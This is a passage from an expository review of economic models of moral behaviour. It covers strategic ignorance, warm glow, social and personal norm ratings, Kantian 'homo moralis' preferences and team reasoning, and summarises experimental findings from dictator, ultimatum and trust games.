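People can also protect their image by staying ignorant. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang demonstrated this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). Dictators could choose $6 for themselves and $1 for the recipient, or $5 for each. About 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, the dictator still chose between $6 and $5 but did not know what the recipient would get. The recipient's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, the option that paid the dictator $6 also gave the recipient $5. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half did not. When the amounts had not been swapped, only 38% of dictators chose the equal split.

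The groups contained fewer than 20 dictators each, but the result has held up. In *Ignorance by choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined data from 6,531 participants in similar experiments. About 40% avoided free information about how their choice would affect someone else, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

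Warm glow does not explain this behaviour, because the information is irrelevant if pleasure depends on the amount given and useful if it depends on the good done. *I Don't Want to Hear About it* (Nyborg, 2008) uses a version of the moral-ideal model to show that a person who measures herself against an ideal may have good reason to avoid the information. Suppose a woman believes that a charity achieves nothing, so her ideal gift is zero. She then learns that it does a great deal of good, which raises her ideal to $20. If giving g dollars now leaves her with discomfort worth (20 − g)²/20 dollars, her best response is to give $10 and bear $5 of discomfort. The news leaves her $15 worse off, so she would have paid to avoid it. Someone who follows a rule against knowingly harming others has a similar reason to avoid information.

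Ignorance also makes a choice weaker evidence of a person's character. Grossman and van der Weele, in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, model people who learn what kind of person they are from their own actions. Knowingly taking an extra dollar when it costs someone else $4 is strong evidence of selfishness, but failing to click a button to find out whether the choice hurts someone else is weaker evidence.

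Some participants may be inattentive or incurious. To allow for this, Serra Garcia and Szech (2019) had people choose between a sure payment and an envelope that contained either a donation or nothing, and varied the price of looking inside first. In a comparison version, the envelope could hold money for the participant instead of a donation, so curiosity mattered but morality did not. People would pay a little to stay ignorant when a donation was at stake. The share who stayed ignorant fell by about 50 percentage points when they were offered a small reward for looking instead of for not looking.

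### Is warm glow selfish?

A donor who gains pleasure from giving does not necessarily give for the sake of the pleasure, since she may feel it only because she already cares about the people she helps. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made a similar point in *Psychological Egoism* (1958) using a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln is supposed to have stopped his coach to rescue some piglets from drowning, and then to have called the act selfish because he would otherwise have had no peace of mind. Feinberg replied that Lincoln could not have suffered over the piglets unless he already cared what happened to them, so his relief came from getting something he wanted for their sake.

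The same holds for a donor who is glad that a child has books. Her pleasure depends on her valuing that outcome, so it can't fully explain why she values it. We also can't infer what she was aiming at from a term in a utility function, because the function only ranks her options.

Feinberg's reply is weaker for other kinds of warm glow. Someone who enjoys feeling generous must value being generous but may care little about the people he helps, and someone who enjoys applause need only value applause. Andreoni's g covers all of these people, and he has described the term "warm glow" as a reminder of how much remains to be learned about where the feeling comes from. Their gifts may be identical until circumstances change. The donor who cares about the child gives less when someone else buys the books, while the one who wants applause gives less when nobody is watching.

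## Adding a term for norms: what others approve of and what one thinks right

Warm glow depends on the size of a gift. A norm term instead puts a value on the act itself, judged against the other things the person could have done. Most models of this kind share a formula:

u(a) = V(m) + w × N(a)

Here a is an act, m is the money it brings the chooser, and V is the value of that money to her. N(a) is a rating of how right the act is, from −1 for clearly wrong to 1 for clearly right, and w is how much she cares about doing right. If w is zero, her utility depends only on her own money. If w is 3 and V equals the number of dollars, she would give up as much as $6 to do something rated 1 instead of something rated −1.

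Suppose that keeping all $10 has a rating of −0.8 and splitting it has a rating of 0.9. Keeping is worth 10 − 0.8w and splitting is worth 5 + 0.9w, so a dictator splits if her weight, w, is above about 2.9. Now suppose she can also take one of the recipient's dollars. Keeping the $10 looks less bad by comparison, and its rating rises to −0.1. She then splits only if her weight is above 5. Dictators with weights between 2.9 and 5 switch from splitting to keeping, although both options pay the same as before. If taking the dollar has a rating of −0.9, only dictators with weights below 1.25 take it.

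With invented ratings like these, the formula could fit any choice. It becomes testable only if researchers can measure the ratings independently of the choices they want to explain.

They also have to decide whose view the rating should record. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, used the injunctive norm, which they treated as a judgement that members of a society share. Capraro and Perc proposed using the personal norm instead, so that the rating of an act can differ from one chooser to the next. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, included both:

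u(a) = V(m) + γ·S(a) + δ·P(a)

S(a) is what the chooser believes society thinks of the act, P(a) is what she thinks of it herself, and γ and δ are the weights she puts on each. In 2020, Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov calculated the rating from the payoffs instead of asking people for it.

### Paying people to guess what others think

People who are asked what society approves of may give their own opinion or answer carelessly. Krupka and Weber therefore turned the question into a game. In their study, 199 students read about a dictator game but never played it. The students rated every act open to the dictator as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The experimenters then picked one act at random and paid $5 or $10 to each student whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session.

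A student who sees nothing wrong with keeping the money, but thinks that most people condemn it, does best to answer "very inappropriate". Each student is trying to match the others' answers, and a shared norm is the obvious thing to agree on. The students could also have earned the bonus by all giving the same answer to every question. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral answer because students might have chosen it simply as an easy way to match. In practice, the ratings varied from act to act in ways that made sense.

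*When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) later tested the method on tipping and punctuality, for which norms are known to differ between countries. Foreign-born students gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their own country, as expected if the method picks up the norms of a particular group.

Krupka and Weber scored the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and averaged them. Some students rated a standard dictator game, in which the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. Others rated a "bully" version, in which both start with $5 and the dictator may give or take up to $5.

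| Final amounts (dictator, recipient) | Rating, standard version | Rating, bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Students judged an unequal result more harshly if the dictator had to take money to reach it. They also judged giving everything away much less favorably than giving half.

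Their ratings of List's game, in which dictators had $5 to divide, resemble the invented example. Keeping everything was rated −0.75 when dictators could only give, and −0.26 when they could also take $1. Leaving a different game with all $10, so that the recipient never learns of the game, was rated −0.07.

### From ratings to choices

With the standard ratings, a dictator prefers splitting to keeping if her weight is above 3.0, but prefers splitting to leaving with $10 only if it is above 5.3. Dictators with weights between 3.0 and 5.3 share if they have to play and leave if they can, as the reluctant sharers in Lazear and colleagues' study did. If leaving with $9 has the same rating as leaving with $10, dictators with weights between 1.4 and 4.3 will pay a dollar to leave.

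The formula is less accurate for small gifts. Giving $4 instead of nothing improves the rating by 0.94, and one more dollar improves it by another 0.73, so the formula predicts that anyone who gives at all will give half. Yet when Krupka and Weber had 106 other students play the two versions for money, 46% of the dictators in the standard version gave between $1 and $4. They accounted for this by assuming that choices are partly random. The probability of choosing an act is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, so better options are more likely but not certain to be chosen.

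On this assumption, the utility that best fitted the students' choices was 0.656 × dollars + 1.858 × rating. The average student would therefore give up about $5.66 to do something rated 1 instead of something rated −1. The table compares the choices these numbers imply with what the students did.

| Amount left to recipient | Standard, predicted | Standard, actual | Bully, predicted | Bully, actual |
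|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| $5 | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
| More than $5 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

The model correctly predicts more equal splits and fewer small gifts in the bully version, but it underestimates both changes. Capraro and colleagues add that several other experiments found no difference between giving and taking versions, so the behaviour may not be very stable.

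Krupka and Weber had fitted the two weights to these same choices, so they ran a harder test by applying the weights to other researchers' experiments. The predictions generally had the right pattern. When they re-estimated the weights from Lazear and colleagues' data, the price of doing right was $5.68, almost the same as before. In List's data it was only $2.67, and the weights from the $10 games predicted more fairness than List had found.

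List's dictators had less to divide, and the size of the stakes is a difficulty for the formula. Someone who will pay at most $5.66 to do right won't give away $50 out of $100, so the formula predicts that equal splits will disappear as the sums grow. In the experiments described earlier, however, larger stakes reduced gifts only slightly. It would help to make V the logarithm of money, as in Bernoulli's account, because keeping everything would then be worth 0.69 more than keeping half, whether there is $10 to divide or $1,000.

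### Two norms in private and in public

Researchers cannot pay people for reporting their personal norms correctly, because there is no right answer to check the reports against. Bašić and Verrina simply asked 250 participants to rate acts on a six-point scale "according to your own opinion and independently of the opinion of others". In a separate block, the same people rated the same acts on the same scale according to the opinion of society, and earned €0.30 whenever they matched the most common answer.

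The two sets of ratings were closely correlated (0.65 to 0.76), but about half of the individual ratings differed, so the study could test which norm better predicted what people did. Around four weeks later, the participants came to a laboratory and played the games they had rated. They had not known beforehand that they would play them. The games were two dictator games (one with a 40% tax on gifts), an ultimatum game, and a game in which a bystander could pay to punish a stingy dictator. Half of the participants decided in private. The others knew they would have to stand up at the end, say their first name and read out their choices.

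The table gives the value in euros of moving an act one point up each scale, based on the estimates for all four games together.

| Rating | Decisions in private | Decisions read out |
|---|---|---|
| What society approves of | €1.04 | €3.13 |
| What the participant thinks right | €2.50 | €2.75 |

In private, personal norms mattered more than twice as much as social norms. An audience tripled the weight people put on society's view and left the weight on their own view roughly unchanged. This audience effect came from the two dictator games and did not appear in decisions to reject offers or punish.

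Bašić and Verrina also compared the two-norm formula with versions with only one norm. By a common measure of fit that penalises extra terms, the two-norm formula was best in nine of ten comparisons. By a stricter measure, it was best in five, and personal norms alone were best in four. *Personal norms in the online public good game* (Catola and D’Alessandro, 2021) reports that personal norms explained anonymous contributions better than social norms did.

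A dictator game by Arthur Schram and Gary Charness, which Capraro and Perc describe, is further evidence that disapproval affects people's choices only when others can see them. Third parties advised some dictators on what they ought to do. The advice made these dictators more generous if others would see their choice, but not if the choice stayed private.

Not everyone follows the same norm. Capraro and Perc cite an experiment in which personal and injunctive norms conflicted, and some people followed the personal norm while others followed the injunctive one. A weight averaged across people can hide this difference.

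### Waiting at a red light

The weight w is supposed to describe the person, not the game, so it should be possible to measure it in one setting and use it in another. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tried this in 2016 with a task in which participants walk a figure past a row of traffic lights on a screen. The stated rule is to wait at each red light until it turns green. Nobody enforces the rule, waiting helps no one, and every second costs the participant money. How long participants wait therefore measures how much they will pay to follow a rule.

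According to Capraro and Perc, people who followed the rule more also gave more in the dictator game and demanded more before accepting an ultimatum offer. They also returned more in the trust game, where one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. But rule-following did not predict how much people sent in the trust game or offered in the ultimatum game. That makes sense, because sending or offering money can be profitable, depending on what the other player does, while returning money or rejecting an offer never is.

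Capraro and Perc take these results as evidence that giving, returning and rejecting all come from a desire to follow one's personal norms. The task does not show that much, since a person may wait at the light because she thinks rules deserve respect, expects others to disapprove if she doesn't, or does what experimenters tell her. The finding that one tendency underlies both giving and rejecting also fits poorly with Chapman and colleagues' data, in which altruism and punishment were almost unrelated.

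### Labelling an option as the right one

A correlation between ratings and choices leaves it open which of them comes first. Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, tried to change people's view of what was right while leaving the money alone. They used a trade-off game, in which one person chooses between two divisions of money among three people:

- an equal division, which gives 13 cents to each;
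- an efficient division, which gives the chooser 15 cents and the other two 13 and 23 cents.

The efficient division leaves nobody worse off and raises the total payoff by 12 cents. A chooser with Fehr and Schmidt's utility function still prefers the equal division if 4α + β is above 2. Payoff-based models are therefore consistent with either choice, but not with a choice that depends on a label.

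Some participants read that they could "be nice" by giving up 2 cents to restore equality, and others that they could "be nice" by moving from equality to the efficient division. In the first experiment, 47% chose equality when it was described as nice, and 6% did when the efficient division was. When the options were called "more fair" and "less fair", 55% chose equality, compared with 23% when they were called "more generous" and "less generous".

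Participants also played a prisoner's dilemma or a dictator game. If people cooperate and give because they value equality, those who choose equality in the trade-off game should be more generous under either label. If they do so because they value efficiency, those who choose efficiency should be more generous. Instead, those who chose equality were more generous under one label, and those who chose efficiency were more generous under the other.

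| Option labelled "nice" | Option chosen | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Average gift in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 49% | 40% |
| Equal | Efficient | 23% | 19% |
| Efficient | Equal | 15% | 17% |
| Efficient | Efficient | 36% | 30% |

Capraro and Rand concluded that people who give and cooperate have a general preference for doing what is right, whatever that happens to be. They ruled out one rival explanation, that the label works by suggesting what most people choose. Telling participants that four out of five earlier players had chosen equality (or efficiency) had little effect compared with the label.

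One weakness of the design, which Tappin and Capraro pointed out in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, is that the efficient option also pays the chooser more. When equality is labeled the nice option, someone who refuses it may just want the extra 2 cents, which would explain why such people also give less. The reversal also depends on the results under the other label, where very few people chose equality (only 18 in the dictator game experiment). In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the result under that label could easily be due to chance.

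Tappin and Capraro also noted that the nice choice, giving and cooperating all meant doing something, so participants might just have preferred acting to doing nothing. Capraro and Rand had tried to deal with this in their last experiment, where the selfish choice in the dictator game was to take money and the generous choice was to do nothing, and they found the same pattern.

### Causes or excuses

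People who want to keep the money may persuade themselves that keeping it is acceptable. Their ratings would then predict their choices without influencing them.

This is a poor explanation of Krupka and Weber's results, because the students who rated the acts had made no choice that they needed to excuse, and they earned money only by matching other people's ratings. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave much the same ratings. If the ratings were excuses, they should also resemble what dictators did, but about 97% of the students called an equal split appropriate, while only 15% of the dictators in the standard game chose one.

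Participants can more easily distort their reports of personal norms. Bašić and Verrina guarded against this by collecting the ratings weeks before the games, and found the same results among people who said they did not fully remember their answers. They also ran a version in which the experimenters could not link answers or choices to anyone, and the weight on personal norms stayed about the same. So participants do not seem to have rated or chosen as they did to impress the researchers.

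A third factor could still produce both the moral judgment and the choice. Someone who hates inequality may call the equal split right and choose it for that reason alone, in which case the estimated effect of norms would include the effect of a social preference. Only an experiment that changes the norm can separate the two, as Capraro and Rand did with their labels. When they asked 369 other people which option was morally right, 77% named the equal division under one label and 86% named the efficient division under the other.

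The labels may also have influenced choices more directly, by signaling what the researchers wanted. Capraro and Rand say that they were telling participants which choice was appropriate, which experimenters normally try to avoid. A participant who wanted to do what the researcher seemed to want would pick the option called nice, and might give money in a dictator game for the same reason. Only 2 cents were at stake, so participants gave up little by doing so. The experiments show that payoffs alone did not determine the choices, but they are weaker evidence that moral conviction did.

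### Reminders that change nothing

If people care about doing right, reminding them of it might change what they do. Capraro and Perc report an experiment in which asking people, before they donated, what they personally thought was the right thing to do increased online donations to charities by 44%. In a related experiment, the same question made people more generous in a dictator game, and the effect carried over to a prisoner's dilemma they played afterwards.

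Reminders have been much less successful at increasing honesty. Eugen Dimant, Gerben van Kleef and Shaul Shalvi (2020) told people what others do, or what others approve of, before a game in which they could lie for money. Neither message had any effect. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (Capraro, 2024) cites two other experiments. In a 2024 experiment by Huynh and colleagues, simple moral cues did not reduce cheating online. In a 2023 experiment, participants could overpay themselves for work they had done, and a reminder of personal norms made them more self-serving.

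The formula is compatible with all of these results, which is partly a weakness. A reminder can raise the weight on a norm by bringing it to mind, or it can change the rating of an act. Most people already know that lying is wrong, so a reminder may do neither, whereas someone dividing a windfall may not have thought about what is right until she is asked. But this explanation came after the results. The formula does not predict which reminders will work unless researchers measure ratings and weights both with and without the reminder.

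### Where the ratings come from

A model that relies on surveys cannot predict behaviour in a new game until someone has run a survey about that game. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov avoid this problem by deriving the norm instead. They assume that players are dissatisfied when they could have had more, and that an outcome is less appropriate the more dissatisfied it leaves the players.

For example, a dictator can keep $10, split it equally or give it all to the recipient. Each option's score is the sum of the amounts by which each player would have done better under each other option. If the dictator keeps everything, the recipient would have received $5 more from the split and $10 more from the full gift, so the score is 15. Giving everything away also scores 15, because the dictator loses out by the same amounts. An equal split scores 10, because each player would have received $5 more under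 one of the other options. This is the lowest score, so the equal split is the most appropriate act.

If the dictator can also take $1 of the recipient's own money, the most the dictator could have is $11. This adds 1 to the total for keeping everything and 6 to the total for splitting. Both totals are now 16, so keeping everything is as appropriate as splitting. The derived norm depends on the menu, as the measured ratings do, even though it is calculated entirely from monetary payoffs.

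This approach fails when honesty leaves everyone with less money. Suppose that a sender can tell the truth, which earns both players $1, or lie, which earns both $2. Nobody is dissatisfied after the lie, but after the truth each player has $1 less than they could have had. The lie therefore pays the sender more and has the better rating, so the approach predicts that the sender will lie no matter how much weight the norm gets. Capraro and Perc point out that a significant share of people tell the truth in such games, and that these people also tend to give and cooperate in other games.

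The trade-off game raises the same problem. The efficient division leaves no one dissatisfied, so the derived norm favours it however the options are labelled. Yet about half of the participants chose equality when that was the "nice" option. In general, if one option is at least as good as another for everybody and better for somebody, the derived norm never favours the worse one. A surveyed rating can favour the worse option, because people may object to a lie even if it leaves nobody worse off.

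Other researchers have looked at how a person's standard responds to what others do. Masclet and Dickinson (2019), in *Incorporating Conditional Morality into Economic Decisions*, let each person start with a moral target K and adjust it to others' behaviour. In a simple case, the adjusted target is

(1 − θ)K + θ × (what others do)

where θ is how easily the person is influenced. A woman who thinks she ought to contribute $10 to a public good, and sees others contribute $4, will have a target of $7 if θ is one half. Missing the target makes her worse off, as in Brekke and colleagues' model, but now other people's stinginess partly excuses her own.

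The weights may change too. In *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025) simulated a population whose members copy people who are doing well. They copy whether those people cooperate and how much those people care about acting on their stated beliefs and agreeing with others. Under some conditions, a population of identical people splits into two groups that cooperate at different rates and hold different values. If that happens in real societies, a single average weight would describe neither group. This is a mathematical possibility that no experiment has yet tested.

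In *Norms and norm change*, Alger (2025) derives personal norms from preferences. People in the model care about their own payoff, about what would happen if everyone acted as they do, and about sacrificing more or less than others. Together, these concerns determine what each person thinks right and how many others must cooperate before she will.

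## Asking what would happen if everyone did the same: Kantian and team reasoning

An earlier, simpler model was based on the second of these concerns, what would happen if everyone acted alike. A selfish player considers only what they will get from an action, while a player in this model also considers what they would get if everyone took it. Economists call this reasoning Kantian, because Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. In a related idea, team reasoning, people start by asking "What should we do?" Both are attempts to explain cooperation without assuming that people enjoy giving or fear disapproval.

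### Part selfish, part Kantian

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, combined the selfish question and the Kantian one in a single utility function. For two players who choose from the same options, it is

u(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

Here x is the player's own act and y is the other player's. π(x, y) is the money she gets from the two acts, and π(x, x) is what she would get if the other player also did x. The formula doesn't include the other player's money. The number k, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. She gives some weight to what would happen if the other player copied her, though she doesn't believe that he will.

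The table applies the function to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with its payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 3k |
| **Defect** | 5 − 4k | 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator, for instance, is worth (1 − k) × 5 + k × 1, because two defectors would get $1 each. Cooperating is best against a cooperator if k is at least 1/2, and best against a defector if k is at least 1/3. A player whose k is between 1/3 and 1/2 defects against a cooperator and cooperates with a defector. A fixed altruistic weight also led to this pattern, but people in experiments tend to do the reverse.

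In a 2012 working paper version, Alger and Weibull also let players randomise. With these payoffs, two players with the same k never cooperate if k is below 1/4 and always cooperate if k is above 2/3. Between these values, each cooperates with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k), which is 43% when k is 0.4.

The model also departs from expected utility theory when players can randomise. Suppose a pure Kantian, with a k of 1, considers tossing a coin to decide. Cooperating for certain is worth $3 to her and defecting for certain is worth $1, so under expected utility theory the coin toss would be worth the average, $2. But she imagines both players tossing separate coins, which makes the four outcomes equally likely, so she values the toss at $2.25, the average of $3, $0, $5 and $1. A utility function can still represent her preferences, but they violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence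 axiom.

### Why evolution might favour Kantian players

Alger and Weibull derived their formula from a model of evolution rather than choosing it to fit experiments. They asked which preferences would survive in a large population where chance brings people together in pairs and those who earn more have more descendants or imitators. The answer depends on how often people with the same preferences meet. They measure this with an "index of assortativity", the chance that someone with a very rare kind of preference meets another person who has it. If each child copies the values of one parent at random, two siblings copy the same parent half of the time, so the index for siblings is 1/2. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the index is zero.

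Suppose everyone in a population defects and the index is 0.4. Then a few cooperators appear. They meet each other 40% of the time and earn $3. The rest of the time they meet defectors and earn nothing, so they average $1.20. The defectors nearly always meet each other and earn $1, so cooperation spreads.

In general, a rare newcomer who does x among people who do y earns π(x, x) with a probability equal to the index, and π(x, y) otherwise. The newcomer's average payoff is therefore the utility of a homo moralis whose k equals the index. If the established population maximises that utility and has only one best act, newcomers who do anything else will earn less on average. Evolution therefore favours a degree of morality equal to the index, and pure selfishness only when the index is zero or when people's acts don't affect one another.

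The proof assumes that people cannot see each other's preferences but know how common each kind is, and that they play an equilibrium given that knowledge. If preferences were visible, other kinds might do better. For example, a responder known to hate unfairness would get better offers in the ultimatum game. The proof also assumes that the matching process is fixed in advance. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets people choose their partners and again finds that evolution can favour a mixture of self-interest and moral concern, though in a different form.

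The theorem is also more informative about behaviour than about motives. Someone who acts exactly as a homo moralis would, for whatever reason, gets the same payoff and survives just as well. So even if the assumptions hold, people need not be asking themselves the Kantian question.

### Changing the equilibrium instead of the preferences

From 2010 onwards, John Roemer developed an approach in which players care only about their own payoffs, but equilibrium is defined differently. Players' contributions form a Kantian equilibrium if no player would want everyone to scale their contributions up or down by the same factor, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires that no player could gain by switching alone.

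In the four-person public-goods game described earlier, if everyone contributes $5 of their $10, each ends up with $15. Doubling all the contributions would raise this to $20, so contributing $5 each is not a Kantian equilibrium, while contributing $10 each is. If one person contributes $8 and the others $2 each, the $14 pool pays everyone $7. This is not an equilibrium either, because the large contributor loses $1 and would want everyone to scale down, while the others would want everyone to scale up. Contributing nothing is also a Kantian equilibrium, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so the definition permits full cooperation but does not guarantee it.

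*Angels and devils on our shoulders* (Gouri Suresh and Studtmann, 2025) counts Roemer among the theorists who replace Nash equilibrium. Alger and Weibull keep it and change the preferences. This matters when people differ, because a Kantian equilibrium describes a group in which everybody applies the same test, whereas the homo moralis formula also gives a Kantian player's best reply to a selfish player.

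Roemer's players are not altruists either. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) contrasts them with players in a Berge equilibrium, where everyone does what is best for the others. But the two ideas often lead to the same behaviour. In symmetric games, efficient Berge equilibria are, with rare exceptions, also Kantian equilibria.

### What should we do?

Team reasoning developed partly in response to a puzzle about a very easy game called Hi-Lo. Two players who cannot communicate each choose High or Low. Each gets $2 if both choose High, $1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

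Almost everyone sees that they should choose High, and in experiments people generally do. Standard game theory does not quite imply that they should. A selfish player is better off choosing High only if she thinks the other player will choose it with a probability above 1/3. He is in the same position, so her reason for expecting High from him depends on his reason for expecting it from her, and so on without end. If each expects the other to choose Low, Low is the best reply, so both choosing Low is a second Nash equilibrium.

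Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that the players should reason as a team. Each player works out which combination of acts would be best for the pair, then does her part in it. The best combination is for both to choose High, so each chooses High. In the prisoner's dilemma, a team that wants the largest total will pick mutual cooperation, which pays the pair $6 in total, compared with $5 or $2 otherwise.

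#### Can individual payoffs do the same work?

Supporters of team reasoning have claimed that it cannot be reduced to individuals with unusual preferences. To rule out Low, a utility function would have to make a player switch to High even when she is sure the other will choose Low. She would then have to prefer both players getting nothing to both getting $1.

The usual social preferences never rule out both players choosing Low in Hi-Lo while keeping both choosing High as an equilibrium. The players always get the same amount, so the penalties for inequality in Fehr and Schmidt's function are always zero and utility is just money. Putting a weight on the other player's money multiplies every payoff by the same number. If that number is positive, both choosing Low is still an equilibrium, and if it is negative, both choosing High no longer is. A wish to repay kindness or unkindness doesn't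 help either. When both choose Low, each is already doing the best thing for the other, given the other's choice, so neither has any unkindness to repay or any way to be kinder.

A less familiar utility function works. It adds a player's own money to d times the largest total that the pair could still reach after her act. Choosing High leaves a total of $4 within reach, and choosing Low leaves only $2. Against a player who chooses Low, High is worth 0 + 4d and Low is worth 1 + 2d, so High is better whenever d is above 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating leaves $6 within reach and defecting leaves $5, so a player with a d above 2 cooperates whatever the other player does.

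Homo moralis can also solve the puzzle. Against a player who chooses Low, High is worth 2k and Low is worth 1, so anyone with a k above 1/2 chooses High. The utility function is built from individual payoffs, but it can still rule out Low because it counts the money each player would get if both chose High, even when the other player chooses Low and nobody receives that money.

If a theory of choice only has to predict acts, these functions undermine the claim that team reasoning is irreducible, at least where there is a single best combination of acts. Supporters of the claim can still reply that the functions reproduce the result of team reasoning without describing the reasoning. The first function requires a player to take satisfaction in having done her part in a joint act even when that act did not happen. It also assumes that the pair has a common goal, which may come from thinking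 as a team.

### How Kantian are people?

A dictator game cannot show whether a generous person is Kantian or altruistic. Suppose each of two players is equally likely to be the dictator, and every dollar given becomes $3 for the recipient. A Kantian considers what she would receive if the other player followed the same rule as her, and she gives everything if k, the weight she puts on this, is above 1/3. An altruist gives everything if more than 1/4 of her concern is for the recipient. A 2021 draft by van Leeuwen and Alger shows that the two motives have the same effect in this game for any multiplier.

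The finished study, van Leeuwen and Alger's *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2023), therefore used games in which one player moves after the other. At Tilburg University, 136 people made choices in 18 such games: six prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. They chose for both roles before learning which one they would have, and also reported what they expected others to do.

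One of the trust games separates these motives. If the first player does not invest, both get 30 points, each worth 17 euro cents. If she invests, the second player can keep the gains, leaving her with 10 points and himself with 90, or share them, so that both get R points. Suppose she is sure he would keep the gains. If she cares only about the actual payments, raising R from 50 to 70 should not affect her decision, since she doesn't expect R to be paid. But if she would share the gains herself, both would get R if everyone acted as she does. With a k of 0.25 and no dislike of being behind, she invests when R is 70 but not when it is 50.

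Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated k together with Fehr and Schmidt's α and β, which measure dislike of being behind and of being ahead. They left out 24 people whose choices produced extreme estimates. They fitted the model to the remaining 112 people, first as a single group and then as two.

| Group | Share of people | α | β | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
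| Dislike being behind or ahead | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Dislike only being behind | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The two groups differed in their attitudes to inequality but had the same k. With three groups, the estimates of k ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Adding k improved the model's fit about as much as adding reciprocity did, even after a penalty for the extra parameter, and adding both improved it about twice as much. In these data, Kantian concern is therefore distinct from reciprocity and inequality aversion.

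The estimated k of 0.10 is too low to make anyone cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier or to rule out Low in the Hi-Lo game. Even with the average dislike of inequality added, defecting against a sure cooperator is worth 3.4, compared with 3 for cooperating. The estimate also depends on how people are assumed to value money. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed logarithmic utility, as Bernoulli had, k doubled to 0.20 and the model fitted the choices better.

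#### Refusing unfair offers

A Kantian concern alone gives a player no reason to reject an ultimatum offer. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) combine a Kantian concern (k) with a dislike of being behind (α), and prove that a player in their model rejects positive offers if and only if α is above zero. They call this dislike "spite" because, in their model, it amounts to wanting the other player to have less.

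Morality does affect how much people demand. If utility is linear in money, a responder rejects any share below

α / (1 − k + 2α)

as long as this is no more than she would offer herself. With an α of 0.5, a purely selfish or spiteful responder (k = 0) wants at least $2.50 out of $10, and one with a k of 0.3 wants at least $2.94. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that morality amplifies spite. But the effect comes from the way the formula divides up the weights. A higher k takes weight away from the money she actually gets and leaves α unchanged, so resentment counts for relatively more. If k were simply added on top of her own money, her minimum would stay the same.

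The model's other prediction depends less on this detail. A person who offers $3 but refuses anything below $4 would always get nothing when playing a copy of herself, so a Kantian has a reason not to demand more than she would offer. With van Leeuwen and Alger's estimates, the model implies that 91 of 96 participants would offer more than they demanded and the other five would offer exactly what they demanded.

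The same data helped to explain why both generous and stingy dictators reject low offers. The model predicts that two of the three estimated types of people will reject some offers. One of these two types gives nothing as a dictator and the other gives a good deal, although their degrees of morality are similar. But the model predicts lower minimum demands than people make in real experiments, so it accounts for the pattern better than for the amounts.

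### Moral consumers

*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) applies homo moralis to the taxation of polluting goods. Economists usually recommend a Pigovian tax, which equals the damage each unit does. If consumers already buy less for moral reasons, the full tax might make them buy too little.

Suppose a product costs $10 to make and does $4 of damage, spread over a large population. People should buy it only if it is worth more than $14 to them. With no tax, a selfish consumer buys it if it is worth more than $10 to her. A consumer with a k of 1/2 asks what would happen if half of the others followed her rule, so she counts half of the damage and buys if the product is worth more than $12. A tax of $2 raises her cut-off to $14, whereas a tax equal to the full $4 of damage would raise it to $16.

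The calculation changes if she knows that the government returns the revenue to the public. Under the full tax, every purchase does $4 of damage and brings the public $4, so others would do no net harm if they followed her rule. She then looks only at the price of $14 and buys exactly when she should. The full tax is best for people who know about the refunds, whatever their shared degree of morality, as long as they are not pure Kantians. The best tax is lower for people who don't know, so no single tax is ideal for both groups. Fosgerau and Weibull cite survey evidence that many residents of Canada and Switzerland did not know about the carbon-tax rebates they received.

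Under a strict cap on emissions with tradable permits, a Kantian who understands how the cap works can behave as a selfish consumer would. If everyone bought more, emissions would stay at the cap and only the price of permits would rise. Someone who gets a warm glow from not buying would still hold back, so researchers could in principle tell the two motives apart by explaining the cap to people and watching what they buy. The paper is purely theoretical and does not include such a test.

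### Which rule should everyone follow?

Asking "What if everyone did the same?" doesn't help when people need to do different things. If a boat goes fastest when the stronger of two people rows and the other steers, it is useless for both to row or both to steer. Team reasoners can assign the jobs directly, while a Kantian has to universalise a rule that covers both jobs, such as "row if you are the stronger, otherwise steer".

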